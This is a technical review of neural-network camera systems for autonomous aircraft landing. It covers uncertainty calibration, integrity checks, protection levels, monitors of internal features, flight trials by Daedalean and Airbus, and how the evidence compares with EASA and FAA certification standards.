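The threshold is only as good as the standard deviations. The network learns them through a training penalty which, for an error $e$ in one coordinate, is normally

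$$\tfrac12\left(\frac{e}{\sigma}\right)^2 + \ln\sigma .$$

The penalty is lowest when $\sigma$ equals the size of the error and rises when $\sigma$ is smaller or larger than that, so the network learns to give larger uncertainties for harder images.

The uncertainties are calibrated if errors of each size occur as often as predicted. For example, about 68% of the true coordinates should be within one standard deviation of the estimate. Valentin and colleagues found their network nearly calibrated but slightly overconfident on LARD images, and they suggest widening each standard deviation by about 20% for safety-critical use. The table shows how false alarms change if the real errors are 20% larger than stated and the standard deviations are not widened.

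| Threshold | False alarms per approach, correct uncertainties | False alarms per approach, errors 20% larger |
|---|---|---|
| 13.8 | 4.5 | 37 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 4.3 |
| 26 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

A small calibration error matters more when the false-alarm target is stricter. Standard deviations that are too large are more dangerous than ones that are too small, because they make $s$ too small and let faults through. Slight underconfidence therefore makes the check less sensitive by Valentin and colleagues' own formula, although they prefer it because they say it keeps the check sensitive.

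The corner positions were accurate. Three networks had mean errors of 0.80, 0.65 and 0.50 pixels with the output stage that averages grid positions, and 1.46, 2.50 and 10.59 pixels with a conventional one. But the team split the images at random, so the networks had probably trained on many of the runways in the validation images. In 2026, Valentin and colleagues trained a different network on LARD 2.0, and its mean error was 1.6 pixels on training images and 4.4 on test images. The median test error was 1.9 pixels, so a minority of images with large errors accounts for much of the increase.

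In *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026), Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues at Airbus add uncertainties to a finished network without changing the corner positions it predicts, because changing them might mean validating or certifying the network again. On everyday photographs of people, extreme errors were more common than under a normal distribution. The normal distribution fitted the errors on landing images much better. This matters because the frequency of extreme errors determines how often a high threshold produces false alarms.

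Klushyn and colleagues also discard the most uncertain corners before calculating the position. In the geometric check above, discarding one corner would leave six measurements for six unknowns, with none to spare for the check. The Airbus system solves for only the three position coordinates, so it still has three spare measurements when it uses three corners.

### Faults that fit a wrong pose

Valentin and colleagues found that their network had placed the far end of a runway 184 m too close. When they simulated the same mistake on all their validation images, the values of $s$ were clearly separated from the normal values.

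That result probably depends on the views in the dataset, because the check detects only errors that are inconsistent with every possible pose. If both far corners move up the image by the same amount, a pose with a slightly different height and pitch fits them almost perfectly. A far end that is 184 m too close also looks slightly too wide, and the check can detect this extra width.

The effect can be small. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) simulates a 12-megapixel camera. If that camera viewed a runway 3,000 m long and 50 m wide from 2 km away, the far end would look only 2.8 pixels too wide. With a standard deviation of one pixel, this adds about 4 to $s$, so a check with a threshold of 13.8 would usually not detect it, but the estimated height would be only about 3 m too low. From 500 m away, the same mistake adds about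 17 to $s$.

The more serious blind spot is an error that all the corners share. If they all shift to the right by the same amount, a small change in heading explains the shift. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that perfectly correlated errors can leave no mismatch at all. Two other mistakes also fit perfectly:

- The network accurately locates the corners of a parallel runway of the same size. The calculated position is then wrong by the distance between the runways.
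- The network labels each corner as the one diagonally opposite. A rectangle looks the same after half a turn, so the solver places the aircraft at the other end of the runway.

A compass would reveal the second mistake, but detecting the first takes an independent estimate of position.

Zhu, Meurer and Günther's *Integrity of Visual Navigation* (2022) gives further reasons why satellite methods don't transfer directly to cameras. Sometimes more than half of the points found in an image have a consistent bias, which repeating the detection does not remove. The solver can also settle on a wrong pose that fits nearly as well as the right one. If 60% of the measurements share a large bias, a program that rejects outliers will discard the good measurements because they are in the minority.

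### Bounding the error that remains

An estimate that passes the check may still be wrong, so Beyer Bruvik and colleagues calculate how wrong it could be. Their protection level is a bound on the pose error that holds with a chosen probability even if the check has missed a fault. If the bound is larger than the alert limit, which is the largest error the operation can tolerate, the system declares itself unavailable. For each direction $j$, the protection level is

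$$\mathrm{PL}_j = g_j\,\lambda + k\,\sigma_j .$$

The first term covers an undetected fault. In it, $\lambda$ is the largest mismatch from a fault that has more than a small, chosen probability of staying below the threshold, and $g_j$ is the pose error per unit of mismatch for the most damaging fault. The second term covers ordinary noise, where $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of the pose estimate in direction $j$. For the risk levels in the simulations, $\lambda$ is about 7 and $k$ is about 4.6.

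With four corners and one pixel of noise, the bound on distance along the track was over 700 m at a range of 2 km. The bounds on sideways position and height were 24 to 52 m. *Integrity of Visual Navigation* puts the alert limit for landing at around ten metres, so this system would be unavailable.

Taking the aircraft's orientation from other sensors reduced the bounds to about 2.5 m sideways, 6 m in height and just under 140 m along the track. The first two are small enough to be useful. The third still matters because, on a 3 degree path, a 140 m error in distance changes the aircraft's correct height by about 7 m.

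Using more keypoints also tightens the along-track bound, which at 1 km fell from over 400 m with four keypoints to about 32 m with twenty. But the calculation assumes the keypoints' errors are independent. Errors in keypoints along the same runway edge are probably correlated, so the real improvement may be smaller.

The four-corner bound covers faults in only one corner at a time. If two corners are wrong, the other two give four measurements, too few to determine six unknowns. The 184 m mistake involved two corners, so this bound would not cover it. The assumed fault rate of 1 in 10,000 per corner is a placeholder, since nobody has yet measured how often such networks fail in this way.

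### Looking inside the network

The network can produce four precise corner positions even when the image contains no runway. Valentin and colleagues (2026) therefore look for runway structure in the network's internal features, as European guidance on machine learning in aviation suggests.

Their network divides a 224 by 224 pixel crop into 256 patches and represents each patch by 384 numbers. The numbers are hard to interpret individually, so the team approximated each list as a weighted sum of a few learned patterns:

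$$z \approx x_1 d_1 + x_2 d_2 + \dots + x_{512} d_{512},$$

where at most eight of the weights $x_j$ are not zero. Each pattern $d_j$ is one feature.

The team then compared how often each feature was active in pictures from four of LARD 2.0's image sources, to separate runway structure from visual style. A feature active about equally often in all four probably responds to something they share, such as runway edges or threshold markings, while one active mainly in X-Plane's pictures probably responds to X-Plane's graphics. The team labelled the half of the features whose activity varied least between sources "contentful" and the other half "stylistic".

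The contentful features accounted for 82% of the total influence on the corner positions in this network, which had a median error of 1.9 pixels. They accounted for 80% in a network trained from scratch, which had a median error of 3.2 pixels. The high share is reassuring, but it evidently doesn't distinguish a more accurate network from a less accurate one.

The monitor calculates the probability that an image contains enough structure to support an estimate:

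$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_j \beta_j a_j)}},$$

where $a_j$ is 1 if feature $j$ is active and 0 otherwise. The team required $b$ to be zero or negative and every $\beta_j$ to be zero or positive. An image with no active features therefore gets a low score, and each feature can only raise it. Training selected 34 of the 512 features, 78% of them contentful. When the monitor rejects an image, engineers can see which features were missing.

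The monitor achieved an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.96, which means that a random acceptable image scores higher than a random unacceptable one 96% of the time. During a landing, such a monitor could still miss many unacceptable images. If both groups' scores followed normal distributions of equal width, a threshold that rejected only 1 in 1,000 acceptable images would accept about 73% of the unacceptable ones. A threshold that rejected 1 in 100 acceptable images would still accept 44% of the unacceptable ones.

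The test was also artificial. For the acceptable images, the team cropped pictures at random until a crop contained the whole runway. For the unacceptable ones, they chose crops that left all four runway corners outside the frame. The test therefore measures how well the monitor detects missing corners, not how well it recognizes a runway in glare or behind fog. In flight, the first stage is more likely to crop a taxiway by mistake than empty countryside, because it selects things that resemble a runway.

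Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that all four image sources may share a quirk, such as clear skies. A feature that responds to clear sky would then count as contentful. They have also not shown that retraining the network produces the same features each time.

Parallel runways remain a problem because the wrong runway also has edges and threshold markings. During training and testing, the team painted a small coloured square in the corner of each image to tell the network whether to use the left, right or centre runway. If the network used the wrong runway despite the square, both this monitor and the geometric check would probably accept the result.

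### From an estimate to a set of possible positions

A perception contract gives the estimates allowed for each true state, but an aircraft in flight has an estimate and needs to find the possible true states. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) describes how to learn a set $\mathcal A(x, \hat y)$ that should contain the true value $y$ of whatever the camera is measuring, given the vehicle's state $x$ and the estimate $\hat y$. A landing controller could use such a set to check that every possible position of the aircraft is inside the requirement region, not only the most likely one.

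The set is an ellipsoid whose centre and shape come from a small neural network. Training penalizes ellipsoids that exclude the true value or are large.

Sun and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1 - 2e^{-2N\epsilon^2}$, the true miss rate is at most the average training loss plus

$$\frac{12}{\alpha} L_g \sqrt{\frac{p}{N}} + \epsilon,$$

where $N$ is the number of samples, $p$ the number of network parameters, $\alpha$ a training constant and $L_g$ a measure of the network's sensitivity to its parameters. Their network has about 10,900 parameters and they used 5,000 samples, so the square root is about 1.5. The bound is then below 100% only if $L_g/\alpha$ is less than about 0.06. They don't report that ratio, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

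They tested the method on a real drone with a camera and a landing pad marked with a pattern similar to a QR code. A motion-capture system tracked the drone accurately, but the drone had to find the pad by camera. Most of the error came from a time lag between the two systems. The drone followed this procedure:

1. Estimate the pad's position and compute the ellipsoid.
2. If the ellipsoid fits inside a box 10 cm long, 10 cm wide and 5 cm high, fly to the top of its centre and switch off the motors.
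3. Otherwise, fly towards the centre, stop at the ellipsoid's surface and measure again.

The drone, which measured again when its first estimate was uncertain, landed safely in all 10 trials, while a version that always relied on its first measurement failed in 9 of 10. Measuring again helped, but a simpler rule, such as always measuring twice, might also have worked. Sun and colleagues note that a new measurement isn't guaranteed to be better than the last.

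In separate tests, the ellipsoid missed the pad's true position 0.19% of the time with the same camera lag as in training. As the team increased the lag in four steps, the miss rate rose to 0.93%, 2.05%, 4.07% and 11.05%. The learned set did not reflect the change because the lag was not one of its inputs. Glare could have the same effect on a set learned from landings in ordinary light.

### What happens after an alarm

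An airliner on approach moves at about 70 m/s and, unlike a drone, can't stop to take another image. One rejected image doesn't have to end the landing, because a Kalman filter can skip it and use inertial sensors to update the position until the next good image. Klushyn and colleagues pass each position estimate from the camera to such a filter, along with its uncertainty. The filter gives bad estimates too much weight if the stated uncertainty is too small, and makes little use of the camera if it is too large.

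A camera fault that grows slowly may shift the filter's position estimate before the alarm triggers. That error will persist after the software rejects the camera, because the inertial sensors can only track movement from the position they start with.

In *Vision-integrated navigation system for aircraft final approach*, Watanabe, Manecy and colleagues (2019) combine a camera with other sensors in one filter, so that an aircraft can continue its approach if the instrument landing system or satellite guidance fails. Their filter also corrects for image-processing delay. At 70 m/s, an aircraft travels 7 m in a tenth of a second.

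*Vision-Integrated Systems for Safety-Critical Aviation Applications* (Thys, Macabiau and colleagues) proposes keeping the camera and satellite signals in separate systems. One system combines satellite signals with inertial sensors and a barometer, and the other uses the camera in place of the satellite signals. The aircraft uses the first until satellite guidance fails, then switches to the second. A camera fault therefore cannot corrupt the satellite position, and the satellite system doesn't need stricter safety targets to allow for camera faults.

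They also estimate how often each kind of failure can be allowed to happen. They start from a limit of one accident per 100 million approaches, assume ten incidents for each accident, and divide the allowed incidents equally between lost and misleading guidance. They assume lost guidance leads to an incident one time in 2,000, because the crew can usually take over by eye, and misleading guidance one time in 7. This gives limits of one loss of guidance per 10,000 approaches and 3.5 cases of misleading guidance per 10 million.

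By these figures, misleading guidance is nearly 300 times as dangerous as an interruption, so a monitor should be designed to raise many false alarms rather than miss one fault. But the factor of 2,000 depends on the crew being able to see the runway. For an aircraft without a pilot, a false alarm near the ground could be far more dangerous.

Thys and colleagues allow the camera's monitor to raise a false alarm in up to 3% of approaches. Under international standards, only interruptions in the last 15 seconds count against this limit. They assume one check a second, so a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 per check would affect 1.5% of approaches. At 30 checks a second, the same rate would affect up to 36%, and meeting the 3% limit could require raising the alarm threshold from 13.8 to about 19.

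The limit on missed faults is based on the assumption that the camera gives a seriously wrong measurement in 1.6 of every 10,000 approaches. Dividing the allowed risk from such faults by this rate gives a limit of about 1 missed fault in 1,000. The allowed risk is printed as $1.6\times10^{-8}$ per approach, but it must be $1.6\times10^{-7}$ for the figures to be consistent. If only 1% of faults involved the corners of a parallel runway, the geometric check alone would miss ten times as many faults as the limit allows. The assumed fault rate is also uncertain, because cameras lack the decades of operating records that exist for satellites.

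If neither system is usable, the aircraft has to fly a missed approach. High up, a false alarm mainly wastes time and fuel. At 200 feet on a 3 degree path, an airliner is about 17 seconds from the ground and descending at 3.7 m/s, so any delay matters. Soon afterwards, only the runway's two far corners are in view. They provide four measurements, which are too few to calculate a full pose, let alone check one. If other sensors supply the orientation, the four measurements are enough to calculate the position, with one left over for the check.

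## What flight trials have shown

Airbus landed an airliner by camera in 2020, and in 2026 it still described the technology as research. Flight trials test the perception pipeline in real light and moving air, on actual runways. Most public information about them comes from company announcements, which give the number of flights but seldom the errors. The most detailed account comes from Daedalean's work with the FAA and includes the failures.

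### Airbus's airliner

Airbus's Autonomous Taxi, Take-Off and Landing project (ATTOL) began in June 2018. It first achieved a take-off using image recognition instead of the instrument landing system (Airbus, 2020). According to AVweb's *Airbus Autonomous Taxi, Takeoff And Landing Project Reaches Milestone*, the aircraft made eight such take-offs in four and a half hours at Toulouse while pilots monitored. Take-off is easier than landing for a camera-based system because the aircraft starts on the centreline and the system doesn't have to measure its distance from anything.

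AIN's *Airbus Demonstrates Autonomous Flight with ATTOL Project* (2020) reports that the landings followed by mid-2020, in an A350-1000. Airbus (2020) counted over 500 test flights when the project ended. About 450 of them only gathered video for developing the software. Six tested autonomous flight, with five take-offs and landings each, for a total of 30 landings. Even if all 30 were perfect, a failure rate of 9.5% would still be plausible, as it was after AutoLand's 30 simulated landings. Airbus's announcement doesn't include position errors, weather, or how often the pilots had to step in.

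Two more Airbus demonstrators followed: DragonFly, which included automatic diversion and landing in case the crew became unable to fly, and Optimate. In IMV Europe's *Airbus's edge AI vision could land jets without assistance, says R&D leader*, an Airbus manager traces the company's current Vision Landing Application to ATTOL and Optimate, and describes combining cameras with laser scanners and satellite positioning. A good landing using all three would show little about how the camera would perform alone. This matters because Airbus wants an "additional and independent positioning source" for airports without ground equipment, as stated in its *Computer vision, automated landing and embedded AI for tomorrow's cockpits* (2026). Airbus showed the application at the VivaTech fair in Paris in June 2026, according to SAE International's *How Airbus is Developing Artificial Intelligence for Future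 Cockpits* (2026), and called it "far from commercial certification".

Airbus has probably measured far more than it has published. Paul Smith of Airbus presented the company's system to flight testers in a talk titled *Vision-Based Landing System*. The organisers ask people to treat such talks as background material, because they may contain details that reflect badly on a programme. This lets testers speak more frankly to each other, but outsiders don't get the results.

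*Improving image processing for airplane landing systems*, from the EU's research information service CORDIS, reports results from the EU-funded IMBALS project. The project's software detected a runway from almost 6 km away in clear weather and gave accurate positions within the last 3 km. Airbus found that an autopilot could land using this guidance, and the software also worked well on real camera images. CORDIS lists the autopilot and camera results separately, so the autopilot test may not have used a real camera in flight.

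### Two flights in Florida

On 31 March 2021, Daedalean demonstrated its system to the FAA in a single-engine Cessna 182 with a camera under the right wing. A pilot flew the aircraft while the system displayed its guidance on a tablet, so the trial could not show whether errors would build up if the system were steering.

Balduzzi and colleagues describe 18 approaches and two final landings. The first flight took off at 12:37 in clear weather with scattered clouds, and the second at 18:06, before sunset.

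| Flight | Runway | Approaches | Approaches in the training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midday | Sebastian 10 | 4 | 25 | Worked, with brief losses of the runway in sharp turns |
| Midday | Vero Beach 12L | 4 | 0 | Worked in two, no lock on the runway in two |
| Midday | Melbourne 9L | 1 | 4 | Worked, on a steep 8 degree path |
| Evening | Vero Beach 12R | 3 | 0 | Worked, with distance and height slightly too low in the first |
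| Evening | Sebastian 23 | 7 | 2 | Engaged at 2.6 km at first, and later as the light faded |
| Evening | Melbourne 9L | 1 | 4 | Never found the runway |

The system lost track of the runway in sharp turns because the slow test computer could run the runway detector only once every 1.4 seconds, and the runway moved too far in the image between runs. Faster hardware should fix that. The two failures at Vero Beach are more concerning, because a parallel runway came into view first and the system could not settle on the right one. Between airports, the system also briefly tracked a river with two bridges, which resembled a runway with its two ends.

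The system worked in five of seven approaches to runways that were new to it. With so few approaches, the result is consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from 4% to 71%.

The last landing was in low light, well outside the system's operational design domain. The camera had a fixed aperture and a 5 millisecond exposure limit, so its pictures were darker than the view from the cockpit, and the FAA's pilots noted that they could see the runway when the system could not detect it. Judging by its position that evening, the sun must have been below the system's 5 degree minimum for roughly the last 40 minutes of the flight. Some of the approaches at Sebastian were therefore also outside the domain, but the system still engaged more than 1 nautical mile (1.9 km) out in all of them.

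Glare is the condition in which AutoLand failed, but few details of it have been published. Balduzzi and colleagues report severe glare, with the sun in view, on the first few evening approaches. But on approaches to runway 12R, which points south-east, the evening sun would have been behind the aircraft. Their only picture of glare comes from the fourth approach, the first towards runway 23, which points south-west. They don't give the sun's angle for each approach, so the flights can't show at which angles the network works.

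The accuracy figures also depend on an imprecise GPS reference. In the first approach, the guidance mostly stayed within 0.3 degrees of the path recorded by GPS, which Balduzzi and colleagues assume is accurate to 10 m. They measure the glide slope from a point 1,000 m beyond the threshold, so an error of 10 m is about 0.37 degrees where the evaluation stops, 0.3 nautical miles before the threshold. This is more than the difference they wanted to measure. They corrected the GPS height at touchdown, which helps, but a trial that aims to measure errors of a metre or two needs a better reference.

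### Wrong guidance or no guidance

The main text and appendix give inconsistent accounts of the two failures at Vero Beach. According to the main text, the system detected on approaches 6 and 8 of the first flight that its estimates were too uncertain, and gave no guidance. According to the appendix, the failures occurred on approaches 6 and 8 of the second flight, when the system locked onto something outside the runway and gave wrong guidance.

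The appendix lists eleven approaches for the first flight and nine for the second, but the main text lists nine and eleven, so the appendix may have swapped the flights. If so, the main text and appendix describe the same two approaches but contradict each other. Otherwise, there were four failures of this kind instead of two.

Balduzzi and colleagues rate a loss of guidance as minor when a pilot is flying by eye, but they rate unnoticed wrong guidance as major with a pilot and catastrophic without one, because the aircraft could fly into the ground. Daedalean had not finished its check for unfamiliar images and had switched it off for the trial. Balduzzi and colleagues say the later version easily recognizes the failures in the appendix and gives no guidance in those cases, but nobody had yet shown this in flight.

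The news coverage conveyed little of this. A summary in AVweb (2022) describes "robust performance" on both familiar and unfamiliar runways. A company video, described in Future Transport News' *Land Safely! Daedalean's Visual Landing System* (2021), shows eight landings from one day in Florida that same month, which may not have been the day of the FAA trial. To Daedalean's credit, the FAA report covers all 20 approaches and links to a video of each.

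### Runways missing from the training data

Daedalean's tests on recorded flights suggest that unfamiliar runways were a general weakness. One of the network's six outputs is how high in the image the runway's long sides would meet if extended. The table gives the errors in this output partway through training, on approaches the network had not trained on.

| Runway | Median error | Error exceeded in 5% of images |
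|---|---|---|
| Valkaria, Florida (in training data) | 1.3 pixels | 6.4 pixels |
| Buochs, Switzerland (in training data) | 1.0 pixels | 15.9 pixels |
| Brno, Czech Republic (in training data) | 6.2 pixels | 52.8 pixels |
| Runways not in training data | 16.8 pixels | 292 pixels |

On the last group, only 23% of the errors were within one standard deviation as estimated by the network, compared with the 68% expected from a well-calibrated network. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the network had memorized some aspects of its training runways and needed more data.

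They then calculated bounds on the network's average error, but left out one runway because its errors were clearly biased and would have skewed the later analysis. They also calculated as if they had a million test images, which they call optimistic. With the roughly 12,000 they had, the bounds on the average error would be about nine times wider. Both choices are openly stated and reasonable for an illustration, but a safety case has to cover runways with biased errors.

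Balduzzi and colleagues divided the permitted positions into 1,000 cells and had images from about 700. The empty cells were mostly positions that are dangerous to fly, such as approaches both steep and far to one side. The researchers also wanted more data from bad weather. Because test pilots avoid such conditions, real flights provide the least evidence near the edges of an envelope, where it is most needed.

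### Developments up to 2026

Daedalean, the company behind the best-documented trial, now belongs to the drone maker Destinus. Destinus completed the purchase in January 2026 for 180 million Swiss francs (about $225 million) and said the team would continue to support civil aviation (Destinus, 2026). In ASDNews' *Destinus Completes Acquisition of Daedalean* (2026), the chief executive also promises faster development of autonomous systems for interceptors, cruise missiles and drones. *Drone Developer Destinus Acquires AI Pioneer Daedalean* (Alcock, 2025) names three Destinus drones that may receive the technology. Work on perception will presumably continue, but a military owner has less reason to publish its failures.

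Other aircraft have landed autonomously, but not necessarily by camera. AVweb's *Merlin Completes Autonomous Landing At EAA AirVenture Oshkosh* reports that a Cessna 208B with Merlin Labs' autonomy system landed at the Oshkosh air show on 17 July 2026, with a test pilot in the cockpit. It isn't clear whether a camera found the runway, and satellite guidance could have been enough, so the landing doesn't show how well cameras can detect a runway. Merlin's technology chief says in Runway Girl Network's *Merlin Labs sees incremental path to pilot-free passenger flights* (2026) that the company is aiming for "co-pilot first, not an empty cockpit".

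Joby Aviation's autonomous Cessna 208B may be more relevant to camera-based landing. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous aircraft capabilities showcased by AFWERX, Joby at Department-Level Exercise* (2025) describes it landing at unfamiliar airfields "using onboard sensors and external imagery". This wording could refer to a camera that finds the runway in flight or to satellite pictures that the crew loaded beforehand.

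Boeing had planned to test the Illinois team's method on an experimental aircraft, but there is no public sign that the flight took place. As a result, nobody has publicly compared a computed envelope with real landings. The FAA's research has continued as theoretical work. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) builds a safety argument for a hypothetical camera system that keeps an aircraft straight after touchdown.

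### How to test an envelope in flight

Manual flights can test half of the claim behind an envelope, namely that each estimate falls inside the perception contract. Conformance depends on the aircraft's state and environment, not on who is steering, so engineers can record the images in flight and check the estimates afterwards. Daedalean's recordings would be enough for this, except for the GPS reference.

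The number of flights needed to measure conformance depends on how long errors last. Daedalean's errors had a correlation time of about 3 seconds, or 18 images, so the 540 images from a 90-second approach are worth only about 30 independent ones. By the sample-size formula used for AutoLand, measuring conformance to within 5 percentage points takes about 1,400 independent samples, or 46 approaches. Measuring it to within 1 point takes about 1,150 approaches. Daedalean once flew 40 approaches in three two-hour flights. At that rate, 46 approaches would take about 7 hours of flying, and 1,150 would take about 170.

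These figures are too optimistic in one respect, because approaches flown on the same evening share the same sun and weather. A hundred evening approaches would provide little evidence of conformance at noon. The flights have to be spread over the conditions in the envelope, which mostly requires waiting for suitable light.

Testing the other half, that the aircraft stays in the requirement region, requires the camera's estimates to steer the aircraft. A published trial of both would need to report:

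- the envelope, contract and requirement region, all fixed before the first flight;
- the starting state of every approach, with the sun's angle to the runway, the brightness and the visibility;
- the estimated and true pose for every image, with the true pose from an independent instrument far more accurate than the contract's tolerance and with a clock that matches the camera's;
- the length of each run of bad estimates, as well as their total;
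- which sensors the controller was using at each moment;
- every approach that the pilot or a monitor broke off, and why.

A safety pilot who takes over early can prevent an accident, but then the trial can't show whether the aircraft would have left the requirement region. Counting every takeover as a failure would make the system look less safe than it is, while excluding them all would make it look safer. Engineers could instead simulate the rest of the landing from the state recorded at takeover, using the errors measured in flight.

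Some approaches should also start just outside the envelope, high enough to break off safely. If these succeed as often as approaches inside it, the envelope is too cautious or has the wrong boundary. For AutoLand's glare region, a crew could fly the same approach twice in one day, once with the sun 14 to 23 degrees from the runway and once with it well to the side.

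## What aviation regulators require and how the evidence compares

Regulators approve an automatic landing system only if the aircraft will touch down outside a defined part of the runway no more than about once in a million landings. The published evidence for camera-based landing falls short of that standard by a factor of tens of thousands. More testing could close part of the gap. It is harder to show compliance in the usual way, because that requires an accepted statistical model of the perception network's errors, and none exists.

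### Where the aircraft may touch down

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets Europe's standards for automatic landing. EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022) gives acceptable probabilities for five events.

| Event | On average | With one condition at its worst |
|---|---|---|
| Touchdown less than 60 m past the threshold | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Touchdown too far along the runway | 1 in 1 million (beyond 823 m) | 1 in 100,000 (beyond 914 m) |
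| Outer wheels more than 21 m from the centreline of a 45 m runway | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Landing hard enough to exceed the structural load limit | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Wing tip, engine or propeller touching the ground before the wheels | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million |

The average figures apply when wind, weight and other conditions vary as they would in service. For the last column, the applicant holds one condition at its worst value and lets the others vary. The FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing* uses the same average figures.

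These limits leave room for moderate errors. An airliner whose outer wheels are 5 m from its centreline can land up to 16 m to either side of the runway centreline. If its sideways errors are normally distributed, their standard deviation can be at most 3.3 m. Along the runway, the standard deviation can be about 80 m if the aircraft aims for the middle of the permitted zone. But a steady height error of 1 m moves the point where a 3 degree path meets the ground by 19 m, so height errors with a standard deviation of about 4 m could account for the full 80 m.

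The worst-case column matters most for a camera. If glare affects 1% of landings and the system never fails in other light, the average limit alone would allow one failure per 10,000 landings in glare, but the worst-case limit allows only one per 100,000. An applicant who can't meet a limit in some condition may exclude that condition from the approval, so a safe envelope like AutoLand's could become a restriction in the flight manual.

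EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.101 Applicability* (2022) also requires automatic landing to be at least as safe as manual landing, and applicants can't count manual landings to lower the calculated risk. But these rules cover only landings guided by radio beams or by satellite positioning with a ground station. No equivalent rules exist for cameras, so the figures are a benchmark for a camera system rather than a legal requirement.

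### One catastrophic failure per billion hours

Equipment failures have a stricter target. Large passenger aircraft may have no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and Valentin and colleagues note that the actual rate of fatal accidents is within a factor of 10 to 100 of this. The FAA requires faults that prevent both a safe landing and a missed approach to be "extremely improbable", meaning about one in a billion per flight hour. If the system detects such a fault and warns the pilot in time, it need only be "extremely remote", or about one in ten million per flight hour.

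Engineers combine the failure rates of separate parts rather than testing a whole system for a billion hours. Suppose a flight computer fails once per 100,000 hours. For a system designed to keep working after one fault, the FAA considers the period from 200 feet to touchdown, which lasts about 17 seconds for an airliner. The chance that the computer fails in that time is about 1 in 20 million. If a second, independent computer can take over, the chance that both fail in that time is about 2 in a million billion.

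This calculation doesn't work for mistakes by a neural network. A network that misreads runways in low sun has that weakness from the day its training ends, and will make the mistake whenever the same view recurs. The 17-second limit therefore doesn't reduce the risk, and neither does a second copy of the network, which would make the same mistake on the same image.

### Why simulation works for radio beams

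Applicants rely mostly on simulation to show that conventional automatic landing systems meet the touchdown limits. EASA asks them to vary the aircraft's weight, balance and flap settings, the wind and turbulence, the guidance signal, and the equipment tolerances. They must also consider the airport's elevation and temperature and the ground under the approach, including a runway that starts just behind a 6 m sea wall. They then check the simulation against flight tests, typically with about 100 landings.

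A hundred landings without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3%, which is 30,000 times the average limit. The simulation provides the rest of the evidence, and regulators accept it because its inputs have agreed models. EASA publishes models of wind and guidance signals, and for satellite landing systems the FAA also provides a model of guidance errors, including those caused by faults. If a satellite fault goes undetected, the aircraft must still meet touchdown limits of 1 in 100,000, however rare the fault is. The applicant may treat the error as constant throughout the approach, because that is the worst case.

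Cameras have no agreed error model. Ground equipment transmits a radio beam to an international standard, whereas a camera depends on how the runway looks, which varies with worn paint, sunlight and surroundings. Thys and colleagues say that existing models of visual errors cover only specific scenarios and don't yet meet civil aviation's requirements. Valentin and colleagues trained their network to report its uncertainty about the position of each runway corner, but these estimates can't stand in for an agreed model because they are reliable only where the network generalizes well.

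An applicant could measure the network's errors in a simulator and use them as the error model. It is difficult to show that real errors follow the same distribution, since the LARD 2.0 detectors performed differently on each source of images. A hundred validation flights could reveal a large difference between simulated and real errors, but not a rare mistake that occurs only at certain runways in certain light.

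Regulators allow some extrapolation from flight tests. For example, an applicant who has flown landings at an airport 5,000 feet above sea level can use simulation to gain approval up to 8,000 feet. This is reasonable because thinner air changes an aircraft's behaviour gradually and predictably. A similar rule for sunlight would be much less safe, because tests with the sun aligned with the runway would not have predicted AutoLand's failure in glare.

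### What EASA asks of a learned component

Engineers normally assign software a design assurance level rather than a failure rate. The levels run from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software with no effect on safety. Higher levels require more rigorous evidence that the program does what its specification requires and nothing else. A neural network has no line-by-line logic to trace back to a specification, so EASA has proposed a different process called learning assurance.

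The conventional process is V-shaped. Engineers divide the system's requirements into requirements for each part, build the parts, then test the parts and finally the whole. For a learned component, EASA adds steps that turn the V into a W:

1. Define the operational design domain (ODD), and collect data that represent all of it.
2. Train the network, and verify it on data kept separate from training.
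3. Convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer, and verify it again, because conversion can change its output.
4. Test the component within the complete system.

According to Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, applicants must provide numerical bounds on how well the network generalizes and verify the network against a formal specification. They must also show that it behaves stably throughout the operational design domain, including in unusual combinations of conditions. Testing alone isn't enough, because no finite set of images covers every possible input. EASA's guidance also calls for in-flight monitoring of the network's inputs, outputs and internal representation.

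The table compares these requirements with the landing research.

| EASA's requirement | Closest published work | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| A defined ODD with representative data | LARD 2.0, for position and attitude | Covers only good weather, with little variation in light |
| Bounds on generalization | Daedalean's bounds on average error | Exclude a runway with biased errors |
| A formal specification | Perception contracts | Networks meet them in only a share of images |
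| Stable behaviour throughout the ODD | Searches for failures in simulation | Vary only a few conditions at a time |
| Monitoring in flight | Checks on conditions, corner positions and internal features | Some wrong-runway errors can pass all three |

Christensen and colleagues meet the requirement for correct behaviour in a simplified collision-avoidance system, where a large table already gives the correct advice for every combination of inputs on a grid. They train a network to reproduce the table and check it at every grid point. The network gets at least 97% of the entries right, and they store the correct answers for the rest. This method can't work for a camera because nobody could list every possible image of a runway.

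Christensen and colleagues also report that engineers have shown learned systems to be compatible with conventional assurance for only a few applications, and only up to level C, which covers failures whose effects are major but not catastrophic. Balduzzi and colleagues rated unnoticed wrong guidance from Daedalean's system as major with a pilot flying by eye and catastrophic without one. Existing methods may therefore be able to assure a camera system that advises a pilot, but they cannot assure one that lands an aircraft without a pilot.

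### The rules at the end of 2026

EASA proposed general rules for learned systems in November 2025 but has not finished them. EASA (2026) describes the proposal and divides AI into levels by how much people remain involved. A camera display that advises a pilot would probably be Level 1, and a camera-based system that steers the aircraft under a pilot's supervision would be Level 2. Landing with little or no human supervision would be Level 3.

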